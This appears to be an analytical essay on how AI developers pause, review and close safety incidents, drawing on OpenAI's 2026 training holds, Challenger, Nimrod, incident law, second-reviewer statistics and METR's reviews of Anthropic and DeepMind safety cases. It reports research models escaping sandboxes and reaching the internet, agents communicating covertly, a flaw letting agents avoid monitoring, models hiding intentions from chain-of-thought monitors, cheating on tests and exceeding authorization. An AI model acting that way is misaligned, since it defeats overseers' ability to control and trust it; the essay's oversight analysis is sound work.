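In August 2026, OpenAI paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Many Astra and cybersecurity workloads also had to wait until they met what Axios calls a "tougher security standard".

The most specific new requirement was that OpenAI run a monitor that checks every token (roughly, every word) during reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web reports that this adds about 20 percent to the computing needed. That figure shows how much computing OpenAI is willing to use for monitoring, but a monitor that uses a lot of computing can still miss most bad behaviour.

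OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. Four days later, it said it believed, based on retrospective testing, that its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). This is evidence about the company's products, but research work often runs without those safeguards, so a decision to restart training needs evidence about the controls that will be running during it.

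On September 20, 23 days after the restart, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) doesn't identify the training run, so the model may be unrelated to the work that resumed in August. But OpenAI had strengthened isolation, among other things, during the August hold, and isolation still failed in September. "Stronger" controls were a poor condition for restarting, because controls can be stronger than they were in July and still fail to contain a model.

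OpenAI's response was much broader than in June. It stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. In The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company says the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how it had set up its own services. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate when they should have been isolated.

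OpenAI fixed these flaws, tightened its network restrictions, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. On October 1 it resumed reinforcement learning and the internal use of its frontier models.

This was far better evidence than the three failed requests before the July restart, because the testers were trying hard to get out and tested communication between agents as well as internet access. But finding several serious flaws is a reason to expect more. The best evidence for restarting would be a second search, after the repairs, that found nothing serious. Neither The Straits Times nor The Tribune mentions a second search or names the person who approved the restart, although OpenAI wrote in November that it now runs such tests continuously.

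Two separate teams could also estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose each team finds ten flaws, and five are on both lists. The first team has found half of the second team's flaws, so it has probably found about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at 20. Together the teams have found 15, leaving about five. If both teams use copies of the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the estimate will be too low.

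In a statement quoted by The Tribune, OpenAI said it had found no way onto the internet that was both easy for agents to use and hidden from its monitors. There could still be a difficult route that the monitors would miss, or an easy one that they would detect. An easy route is tolerable only if the monitors work and someone responds before the agent does any damage.

METR and Redwood Research reported on October 22 that their pilot review earlier in the year had found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the patches, according to The Straits Times.

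During the same pause, news broke that OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", and this unfavourable result led OpenAI to withhold it.

This result was easier to uphold than the June alert because a release needs someone's approval to go ahead, while a test that is already running continues unless someone stops it. Customers could also keep using the existing version of Astra.

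In November, OpenAI described GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding back a model that needs more time to meet the company's safety standards. That decision may not be final. Whoever eventually signs off on the release should have to show that the model has improved and that the standards have not changed.

### How NASA closed the O-ring problem

A long approval process can fail even when people follow most of its steps. NASA had reviewed and accepted a fault in the space shuttle Challenger many times before it caused the shuttle to break apart on January 28, 1986, killing all seven crew members. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for President Reagan, traced it to a joint in one of the booster rockets, where two rubber O-rings were meant to seal in hot gas.

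In 1982, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, stopped counting the second ring as a reliable backup. The joint became a "Criticality 1" part, meaning that a single failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, but officials at headquarters waived the rule in March 1983 and flights continued.

Hot gas continued to damage the O-rings. After one ring failed to seal on an April 1985 flight, Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, imposed a launch constraint, which is supposed to prevent further flights until engineers deal with a problem. He then waived it for six flights in a row. The commission found that the senior officials who approved Challenger's launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers, though headquarters had received a briefing on O-ring damage the previous August.

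If each repeated waiver had needed approval from one level higher than the last, Mulloy's superiors would have had to decide on the second one, though they might have approved it too.

In December 1985, Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, asked Marshall to close the problem in its tracking system, although Thiokol's engineers were still working on a solution. On January 23, five days before the launch, an entry in the system listed the problem as closed.

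On a call the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch, with very cold weather forecast, engineers at Thiokol, the booster contractor, advised against flying below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the coldest temperature in their experience. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center challenged them. Thiokol's managers then asked for a private discussion, overruled the engineers and signed a recommendation to launch. Nobody had invited safety staff to the call, and the engineers' objections never reached the senior officials who made the final launch decision.

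Both sides also overlooked evidence they already had. They compared the temperatures of only the flights with O-ring damage and saw no clear pattern. The commission added the flights without damage to the comparison. Damage had occurred on only three of the 20 flights with joint temperatures of 66 degrees or more, but on all four of the colder ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of damage on all four would have been less than half a percent.

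The commission also blamed schedule pressure. NASA flew nine shuttle missions in 1985 and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990. The commission believed Thiokol's managers reversed their position to accommodate a major customer.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed part of this account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that managers had mostly followed the rules, and that years of reviews had taught both engineers and managers to treat O-ring damage as normal. If she is right, another signature would not have helped much. Each review started from the previous one's conclusion that the damage was acceptable, so somebody needed to examine the whole record again.

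### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that it was safe to fly. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have been the best chance to prevent the accident.

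Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems, which had compiled the safety case for the Ministry of Defence, had left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". These included the hazard he blamed for the fire, in which fuel could reach a very hot air duct. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave its customer the impression that the work was complete and did not disclose how much was left.

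The ministry's project team could have discovered this by reading BAE's reports carefully, but it signed off on the work and later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, also supported the safety case, but its approval added no protection because it had not read the reports.

Three organisations were involved, and each could assume another had checked the details. They were also under pressure. BAE rushed its work, and the ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20 percent over five years. Many people involved thought the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, so they saw the safety case as paperwork.

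OpenAI reported in November that it had introduced safety cases for its models, and the same thing could happen to them. Printing the number of open and unclassified hazards on the first page, beside the signatures, would be a simple protection. Each approver could also list the documents they had read. Few people would sign beside a statement that 40 percent of the hazards were still open, and those who did would have to explain why.

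The comparison with aircraft is limited because a model's dangerous behaviour may not appear in any document, whereas the Nimrod's duct stayed in the same place for decades and a careful reader could have found the hazard in the drawings. Someone reading the evidence would not have found every flaw that OpenAI's agents found in September, but would notice a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support.

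### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them, together with possible corrective measures, without undue delay. Under the accompanying Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, a developer must send a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. It must then send a final report within 60 days.

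The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does not define when an incident counts as resolved, so the developer makes the first judgement. If the developer treats a contained incident as resolved, it can stop sending updates while the cause remains. The reports must cover the root cause and what the developer did in response, so the EU's AI Office may notice if the response did not address the cause.

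The Code also expects developers to have independent outsiders evaluate their models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. These evaluators assess the model's risks, but the Code doesn't require their approval to close an incident.

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 all use the same definition of a reportable "critical safety incident", according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it, and must demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

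The Hugging Face breach arguably falls outside all four categories. It injured nobody, and Arnold and Llerena consider the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest part of the fourth category to establish. They also object that a developer often can't tell whether an incident meets these conditions until someone has investigated it, and a report is supposed to prompt that investigation. Under such a rule, a developer that wrongly closes a flag as harmless may also conclude it has nothing to report.

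When the laws apply, developers must report little more than the date and a brief summary of the incident. California gives them 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, and New York gives them 72 hours. Arnold and Llerena describe no requirement for a final report in any of the three laws, and no definition of when a developer may close an incident. SB 53 also does not require an outside audit, though large developers must publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

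Arnold and Llerena suggest that if quick reporting would interfere with the response, a developer could send a simple notice first and a fuller report after resolving the event. They also want to know how and when a developer intends to restart testing, and with what safeguards. For that report to be useful, the law would need to define "resolved". It could require evidence that the developer had fixed the cause, and the name of the person who approved the restart.

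## Whether a second check improves the decision

Naming the person who approved a restart makes them accountable but does not ensure that the decision is right, so many safety procedures also include a second review. Suppose one reviewer misses a real hazard 30 percent of the time. If a second reviewer is just as good and makes mistakes independently, both will miss it 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3).

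Watson and Sides (2018) describe two-person checks as a common safeguard in high-hazard industries, one that a company may formally count in its safety case. A company that relies on the 9 percent figure assumes that the two reviewers make different mistakes and that each works as hard as they would alone.

### Shared mistakes and lost effort

Reviewers can all miss the same problem if they rely on the same evidence. If an agent's log leaves out its network traffic, everyone who relies on that log will miss an attack over the network. Redundant aircraft systems can also fail together. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded in flight, and the debris cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems, so having three gave no protection.

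Let m be the chance that one reviewer misses a hazard, and b the share of those misses with a cause that affects both reviewers. The chance that both miss it is then

bm + ((1 − b)m)²

The first term covers hazards that both reviewers miss because of a shared cause, and the second covers hazards that each misses for a separate reason. If m is 0.3 and b is 0.5, the total is 0.15 + 0.0225, or about 17 percent. A third reviewer would lower this to 15.3 percent, but adding more reviewers could not bring it below 15 percent.

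In the earlier example, where one flag in ten was real, two clean checks left a 1.2 percent chance that a flag was real. If half of the misses have a shared cause, the chance rises to 2.3 percent.

Reviewers may also relax because they know someone else will check. If each misses 55 percent of hazards, together they miss about 30 percent (0.55 × 0.55), which is no better than one careful reviewer. If half of the misses also have a shared cause, the pair does no better than one careful reviewer once each misses about 48 percent.

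Psychologists call this loss of effort social loafing. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, describes a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan, who assumed that loafing makes people about 15 percent less reliable with each person added. Under that assumption, a team of two or three is more reliable than one person, but larger teams get worse and eventually become less reliable than one person working alone.

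### Approval by all or by one

The effect of a second opinion also depends on what happens when the reviewers disagree. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) models an organisation in which two fallible reviewers try to accept good projects and reject bad ones. If both must approve, the organisation accepts fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones. If one approval is enough, it rejects fewer good projects but accepts more bad ones.

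In the model, clearing a flag corresponds to accepting a project. The table applies the model to 1,000 flags, 100 of which mark real hazards. Each reviewer wrongly clears 30 percent of the real hazards and wrongly holds 10 percent of the harmless flags, and all mistakes are independent. C is the harm from one needless hold, and a false clearance is 20 times as harmful. The totals don't include the reviewers' time.

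| Who must approve | Real hazards cleared | Harmless flags held | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 10% | 690 C |
| Either of two | 51% | 1% | 1,029 C |
| Both of two | 9% | 19% | 351 C |
| All three | 2.7% | 27% | 298 C |
| All five | 0.2% | 41% | 373 C |

Requiring both reviewers to approve removes most false clearances but nearly doubles the needless holds. Adding a third reviewer still helps, but with five, the extra holds outweigh the few hazards that the last two catch.

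Large panels look much worse when reviewers share mistakes. If half of the missed hazards have a shared cause, the loss is 516 C with two reviewers, 551 C with three and 669 C with five. The loss with five reviewers is hardly better than with one, because the extra reviewers keep objecting to harmless flags long after they stop catching more hazards.

Sah and Stiglitz also show that an organisation that would accept a project on a split decision has no reason to require a second review. In the example, the two reviewers disagree about 204 flags, of which 42 are real. Holding those flags is right if a false clearance is more than about four times as bad as a needless hold, which is nearly always the case for serious hazards.

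A developer could send every held flag to a new pair of reviewers, who could clear it if both agreed. In the example, this would cut needless holds from 19 to 4 percent but raise false clearances from 9 to 17 percent, and the loss would rise slightly, to 376 C. Sah and Stiglitz prove that with enough layers of this kind an organisation could make almost no mistakes of either sort, and that only the cost prevents it, but their proof requires reviewers whose mistakes are independent. An appeal should therefore bring new evidence as well as new people.

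### Double-checking medication

Many hospitals have for decades required two nurses to verify a drug before a patient receives it. Koyama and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) and found only 13 studies that measured errors or how often nurses did the checks. They rated three of these studies good. None measured harm to patients, and only three reported whether and how they had distinguished independent checks from "primed" ones, in which one nurse tells the other what to expect.

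In one trial they rated good, 43 pairs of nurses treated a simulated patient with two planted errors. Only 33 percent noticed a wrong dose when the rules required a double check, compared with 9 percent when they required a single check. For a wrong drug, the figures were 100 and 54 percent. The trial was small, and the difference for the wrong dose could have been due to chance. The two groups also handled different drugs, so some of the nurses may have been more careful because they were giving insulin.

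A much larger trial, published in 1992, covered 129,234 doses on three hospital wards over 46 weeks. The error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 doses with single checks and 2.12 with double checks, which is 29 percent lower. An independent second reviewer who missed 30 percent of errors would have cut the rate by 70 percent. The 29 percent figure is uncertain because the researchers relied partly on voluntary incident reports and errors fell on all the wards as the trial went on.

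A later study in Sydney shows that a rule requiring independent checks can fail to produce them. Researchers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. The hospital's policy required independent checks for most drugs, told nurses not to share details beforehand, and included a flow chart of each nurse's role. Of the 3,563 doses that needed a double check, 36 got an independent one and 3,296 got a primed one, in which the checking nurse was given details beforehand.

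The double checks made no detectable difference to the error rate. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without one, counting departures from hospital policy as well as wrong drugs and doses. Each check took 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

When the check was optional, nurses asked for one about a quarter of the time, and those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37. A nurse who asks for help may have a particular doubt, which gives the second nurse something to look for. But careful nurses may ask more often and make fewer errors anyway, and an observational study can't fully separate these explanations.

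The Sydney results are strong evidence against routinely requiring primed checks, but the researchers saw only 43 independent checks, too few to show how well those work. *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, similarly defends independent checks against the earlier review. It accepts that good studies are scarce but still recommends using independent checks judiciously. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* overstates the case against double-checking when it cites Koyama as showing that the practice, as nurses carry it out, is ineffective. Koyama's review found too little good evidence to decide whether double-checking is effective.

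Nurses can also miss an error in a step they have checked. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that reached the patient although a double check could have stopped them. In 14 of these cases, the nurses had checked the step that was wrong.

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* warns that a documented check may not have been independent. It lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles. Checks on AI flags could also be documented without being independent if a developer requires two names on every closing note but gives the second person no time to investigate.

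### Seeing the first person's answer

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested what happens when a second person sees the first person's work. Participants searched simulated mammograms for the letter E among similar-looking Fs. Only a tenth of the 320 images contained an E, because real targets such as tumours are also rare.

In one experiment, people searched images for targets in pairs, and neither partner saw the other's results. They worked about as hard as people searching alone. The pairs found 71 percent of the targets, compared with 40 percent for one person. Two people who each found 40 percent and made independent mistakes would have found about 64 percent. The pairs also made more false alarms, 3 per 320 images compared with 1.6 for one person.

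In another experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from a partner. Cymek scripted the marks to be correct for the first three-quarters of the images and missing for the rest, which left nine targets unmarked. Second inspectors found 3.05 of these nine on average, about as many as people working alone (3.21). The second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for people who believed they were going first.

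Seeing a colleague's answer therefore didn't ruin the second check. But each group had only about 20 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Cymek's participants also had no other tasks. In an earlier experiment she describes, people checked product quality while handling two other tasks, and second inspectors who saw a reliable partner's ratings checked much less than people working alone.

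A closing note is also more persuasive than a missing mark because it gives a reason. A colleague's explanation can mislead a human reviewer, much as Mythos 5's written reasoning misled Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor.

The first reviewer's reputation also affects the second check. In a proofreading experiment that Cymek describes, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable colleague, but not after a less reliable one. The hardest decisions to review may therefore be those of respected senior analysts, which are also the most awkward for a junior reviewer to challenge.

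Evidence from real mammograms is mixed. In Cymek's summary, some studies found that two radiologists detected slightly more cancers than one, others found no difference, and another found that the extra false alarms outweighed the extra cancers detected. Hiding the first radiologist's result from the second seems to have a small advantage. One comparison found that it slightly improved detection but also led to slightly more false alarms.

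*Lean back or lean in?* (2023) is also relevant to developers who have people review a monitor's output. It tested people who inspected products alongside a robot. According to IFLScience's *Humans Turn To Social Loafing When Robots Help With Tasks*, participants who had seen the robot flag several errors caught fewer defects towards the end of the roughly 90-minute task. The researchers suspected that people were still looking at the products but paying less attention to what they saw.

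### Sharing responsibility for a monitor

Loafing is a bigger problem when two people watch the same system at the same time. Cymek and colleagues had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant, where they could check an automated system's diagnoses against the raw data. People working alone fully checked 112 of 144 diagnoses on average, while those who believed a partner was also responsible fully checked 85.

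The pairs covered 125 diagnoses, not significantly more than one person alone. If both partners had kept up the solo rate and chosen independently which diagnoses to check, they would have covered about 137. The automated system never made a mistake during the experiment, so the researchers measured only effort.

Earlier experiments by Domeinski and others found a similar drop in effort, and also that people with a partner were more likely to overlook a failure. But people working alone in those experiments checked nearly everything, which left little room for a pair to do better.

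In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people working in pairs who expected only their team's result to count found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone, and the pairs did no better than one person. Feedback on individual performance may help, since participants who expected it worked about as hard as people working alone, and their pairs did better than individuals.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule makes three teams jointly responsible for judging the most severe alerts. If nobody records what each team checked, every responder may assume another team has read the logs. OpenAI could reduce this risk by assigning each team a specific question and recording its answer.

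### Language models as second reviewers

A developer without enough staff may use a language model as the second reviewer, or have several models vote. This helps only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same ones, especially if they share a developer or base architecture. The overlap was also larger between more accurate models. Upgrading the reviewing model may therefore reduce its mistakes, but a larger share of the remaining ones will match those of the model under review.

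*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong on a legal knowledge test picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. Weak models in the vote may explain part of the gap. But if 15 models were each right 75 percent of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right on about 98 percent of questions.

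For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer. This is little use in an exam, because nobody knows which model to believe. But a developer deciding whether to close a flag can send every disagreement to a person. That is the rule of approval by all, which would catch more hazards but also delay more harmless flags.

Exam results can exaggerate how often models share mistakes, because the answer key may be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 older models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that all of them missed. Every model chose the same "wrong" answer on one question, and 36 of the 37 did on six others. Some of this agreement came from flaws in the test.

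Models that grade written work may also favour their own. This is hard to measure because, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out, a model's answers may deserve the high ratings it gives them. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) therefore compared how a model ranked its own answer to a medical question with how other models ranked the same answer. Every model ranked its own answer more favourably than the others did, even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1 percent of judgements. Models favoured answers from their own family by about as much as they favoured their own.

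Hiding the models' names did not reduce the bias. The bias was about 8 percent smaller when the judges could see which model had written each answer, so they must have been responding to something in the text. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that links the bias to how familiar or predictable the text is to a model. The bias can also extend beyond a model's own family. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested nine judges on answers from 39 models, and all nine tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves.

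A monitor from the same family as the agent it watches is therefore a poor second reviewer. This is another reason to be cautious about the repair experiments in which Opus 4.8 watched for its own cheating. Using another company's model would probably reduce the overlap, and a developer that doesn't want to send its logs to a competitor could run an outside developer's open-weight model on its own computers.

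### When a second check is worth adding

For the password agent, the second analyst should start with the original alert, the logs and access to the agent, but not her colleague's closing note. She writes down her verdict, and then the two compare their reasons. The evidence for working blind is weaker than the usual advice suggests, since Cymek's pairs did about equally well whether or not they worked blind. But withholding a note for an hour takes almost no effort, and people who are busy with other work seem more likely to rely on a colleague's answer.

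A different method probably matters more, and a weaker check of a different kind can be more useful than a good repeat of the first one. Suppose the first analyst read the logs and missed 30 percent of hazards. If the second analyst also reads the logs and misses 30 percent, and half of their misses have a shared cause, 17 percent of hazards get past both. If she instead runs the agent on new tasks, she may miss 40 percent, but if her misses are independent of his, only 12 percent get past both.

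The second analyst also needs enough time, and a reason to use it. The independent adviser on the Nimrod aircraft supported its safety case without reading the reports behind it. A developer can discourage this by planting hazards and telling each reviewer whether they found them. Airports already insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans, because real weapons are very rare and screeners would otherwise seldom see any.

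Finally, the second analyst must be able to keep the flag open. If the first analyst can close it over her objection and she can't persuade him otherwise, the team will clear 30 percent of real hazards, as it would without her. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is in this position because it can only advise. A disagreement should keep the flag open until someone settles it with new evidence.

If a developer closes 1,000 flags a month and each second check takes half an hour, checking every flag takes 500 hours a month, or about three full-time reviewers. The developer would do better to require a second check for severe flags, let analysts ask for one when they are unsure, and check a random sample of the rest.

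None of these experiments involved closing AI safety flags. The participants gave drugs, searched images or monitored a simulated plant, and the language models answered exam questions or graded answers, so applying the results to flags is an inference.

A developer could test whether a second check helps by planting known hazards among the ordinary flags in its own queue. It would randomly assign each flag to one analyst, to a pair in which the second analyst sees the closing note, or to a pair who work separately. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the share of hazards missed from 30 to 17 percent, it would need about 170 planted hazards in each group. It would also have to count the harmless flags that each group kept open, because a pair that objected to every closure would never miss a hazard.

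## What outside reviewers have changed in developers' safety conclusions

Only a few outside teams have reviewed an AI developer's safety conclusions and published the results. METR has reviewed three arguments by Anthropic that the risk from its models was very low. None of the reviews changed that conclusion, but they led Anthropic to correct some of the evidence behind it.

METR's first two reviews, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered Anthropic's sabotage risk reports. In those reports, Anthropic assesses whether a model might act on its own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe, for example by planting hidden flaws in code. The third, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), concerns whether a model could automate scientific research.

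*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims.

| Review | Time | What the reviewers saw | What they could not see or check |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Ten weeks in 2025 | Unredacted drafts, an internal review, sample test data, written answers, one staff interview | Whether Anthropic's estimates of training compute were accurate |
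| METR on Claude Opus 4.6 | Four weeks in 2026 | The unredacted report, an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | How Anthropic had questioned staff about their survey answers |
| METR on automated research | Seven weeks in 2026 | An internal review, the survey questions, some monitoring results | The conversations with those staff, except in summary |
| Barrett and colleagues on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Six people, one day a week for three months | Public documents | DeepMind's hazard analysis and its description of the system |

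Neither of METR's sabotage reviews states who paid for the work.

### The answer Anthropic corrected in 2025

METR began its first review by sending Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, each of which its assessment would depend on. Several concerned the model's chain of thought. If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down without giving them up, which would make a monitor that reads its reasoning less useful.

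Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

This is the best example in the four reviews of an outsider reopening a question that a developer had settled too early. Anthropic had the evidence but did not look at it closely until somebody asked. However, METR did not find the mistake itself, and might have accepted Anthropic's first answer if the company had repeated it. METR tried to guard against this by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers. It had completed only one interview by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies.

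METR's significant objections fell from six to three during the review, and its minor ones from 17 to nine. These counts are a rough measure of progress, because some of the final objections were new. METR still thought that Opus 4 might hide misaligned aims without having to reason about it in writing, and that it might behave better when it recognised a test. METR accepted the "very low" rating partly because the model's abilities were limited.

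### The survey of 16 employees

By early 2026, Anthropic's models had saturated most of its tests for autonomous work. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to rule out that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three answered that this was likely, and two answered that the model could already do it. Anthropic followed up with those five, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

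One of the five did not directly answer the question. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no", and it expected the company to correct this. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50 percent and one did not answer.

The survey had a larger flaw, because the lowest answer available was "below 50 percent." If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40 percent chance that the model met the threshold, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed it did. The survey's title also named the safety level that Anthropic wanted to rule in or out. Anthropic further weakened the survey by following up only on the worrying answers, though METR saw no sign in Anthropic's summaries that anyone had put strong pressure on the five employees who gave them.

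METR concluded that the risk was very low but that Anthropic's report did not contain enough evidence to establish this. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research. If METR is right, Anthropic closed the question prematurely on the evidence it published, although its answer was probably correct. METR did not reopen the question, because it supplied the missing evidence itself.

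METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report also led to revisions, after which METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. Anthropic privately told METR that an experiment on whether the model could secretly complete suspicious tasks had methodological problems, and that the model's real ability was probably lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

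### The scope of DeepMind's safety case

DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it was as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had situational awareness, meaning it understood what it was and where it was running. According to DeepMind, tests showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both abilities.

Barrett and colleagues looked for cases of severe harm that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a coding error at the trading firm Knight Capital caused 45 minutes of mistaken orders and losses of more than $460 million.

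The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike failures show that a single change can cause enormous damage under ordinary oversight, and a saboteur might need only to make one change look like a mistake. But both were accidents, so they do not show how easily a model could get deliberate sabotage approved. The Knight Capital example is weaker because the loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike failure exceeded that threshold, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone.

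The reviewers' concerns about scope are more convincing. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the safety case, so the reviewers had to write their own definition. The safety case covered "internal deployment", but they could not tell whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. They were also unsure whether the safety case covered people misusing a scheming model, or whether DeepMind had used it in deciding to release Gemini 2.5. A company that closed a flag based on this safety case would not know which uses of the model the decision covered.

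Some of the missing documents may exist inside DeepMind, so the review is good evidence that the published argument was incomplete but weak evidence that DeepMind made a bad decision. DeepMind only clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, which left little opportunity for the exchanges that led Anthropic to revise its reports.

### Checking the argument and checking the evidence

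These reviews mostly checked whether the conclusion followed from the evidence the developer described, which a reviewer can do from documents. Checking the evidence itself requires reading transcripts, rerunning tests and talking to the people who did the work.

METR ran its own tests for Anthropic and found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous model, though METR had not looked for cheating in the same way both times. METR and Redwood went further at OpenAI, where they found a flaw in its monitoring. They probably would not have found it by reading OpenAI's safety documents, because a description of a monitor explains how it is supposed to work. The two groups had not verified OpenAI's patches, so their work justified opening a safety flag but not yet closing it.

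In 2024 the US and UK AI safety institutes jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that jailbreaks could get the model to provide "answers that should have been prevented". This was not a retest after a fix, so it doesn't show that anyone fixed the weakness.

### Reviews that come after the decision

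METR's reviews of Anthropic all concerned models the company had already released. A review after release can still lead a developer to add safeguards or withdraw a model, but it cannot prevent a premature clearance.

Reviewing a model after release provides more evidence. METR wrote that weeks of public use without major incidents made it more confident about Opus 4.6. But a few weeks without a known incident may only mean that nobody has noticed one. Anthropic took about six months to discover the January 2026 incident in one of its hacking tests.

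Testing just before a release can also be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to work inside developers as an embedded evaluator, an outsider with access similar to an employee's. Still, the model that led the attack was never meant for release, so a review tied to a launch would have missed it.

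Waiting for a review could delay every release. METR's first review took ten weeks, a long time for a company that releases several models a year. A reviewer already inside the company could start while the model is still in training, so the developer would only have to wait for the last few checks.

### What came of the September pledges

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Both companies have since begun admitting them, but on quite different terms.

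Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On other subjects, Anthropic staff can talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague.

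The publication terms also improved. During the two reviews earlier in 2026, Anthropic could veto publication but didn't, and METR reworded only one minor point to protect confidential information. Now Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow, predefined categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar* (2026) quotes the terms). This protects readers much better, because METR can tell them when it thinks they are missing something important.

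OpenAI's programme, announced on November 16, is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups:

- Apollo will place six people inside the company for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and plans a separate test of its monitors.
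- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs.

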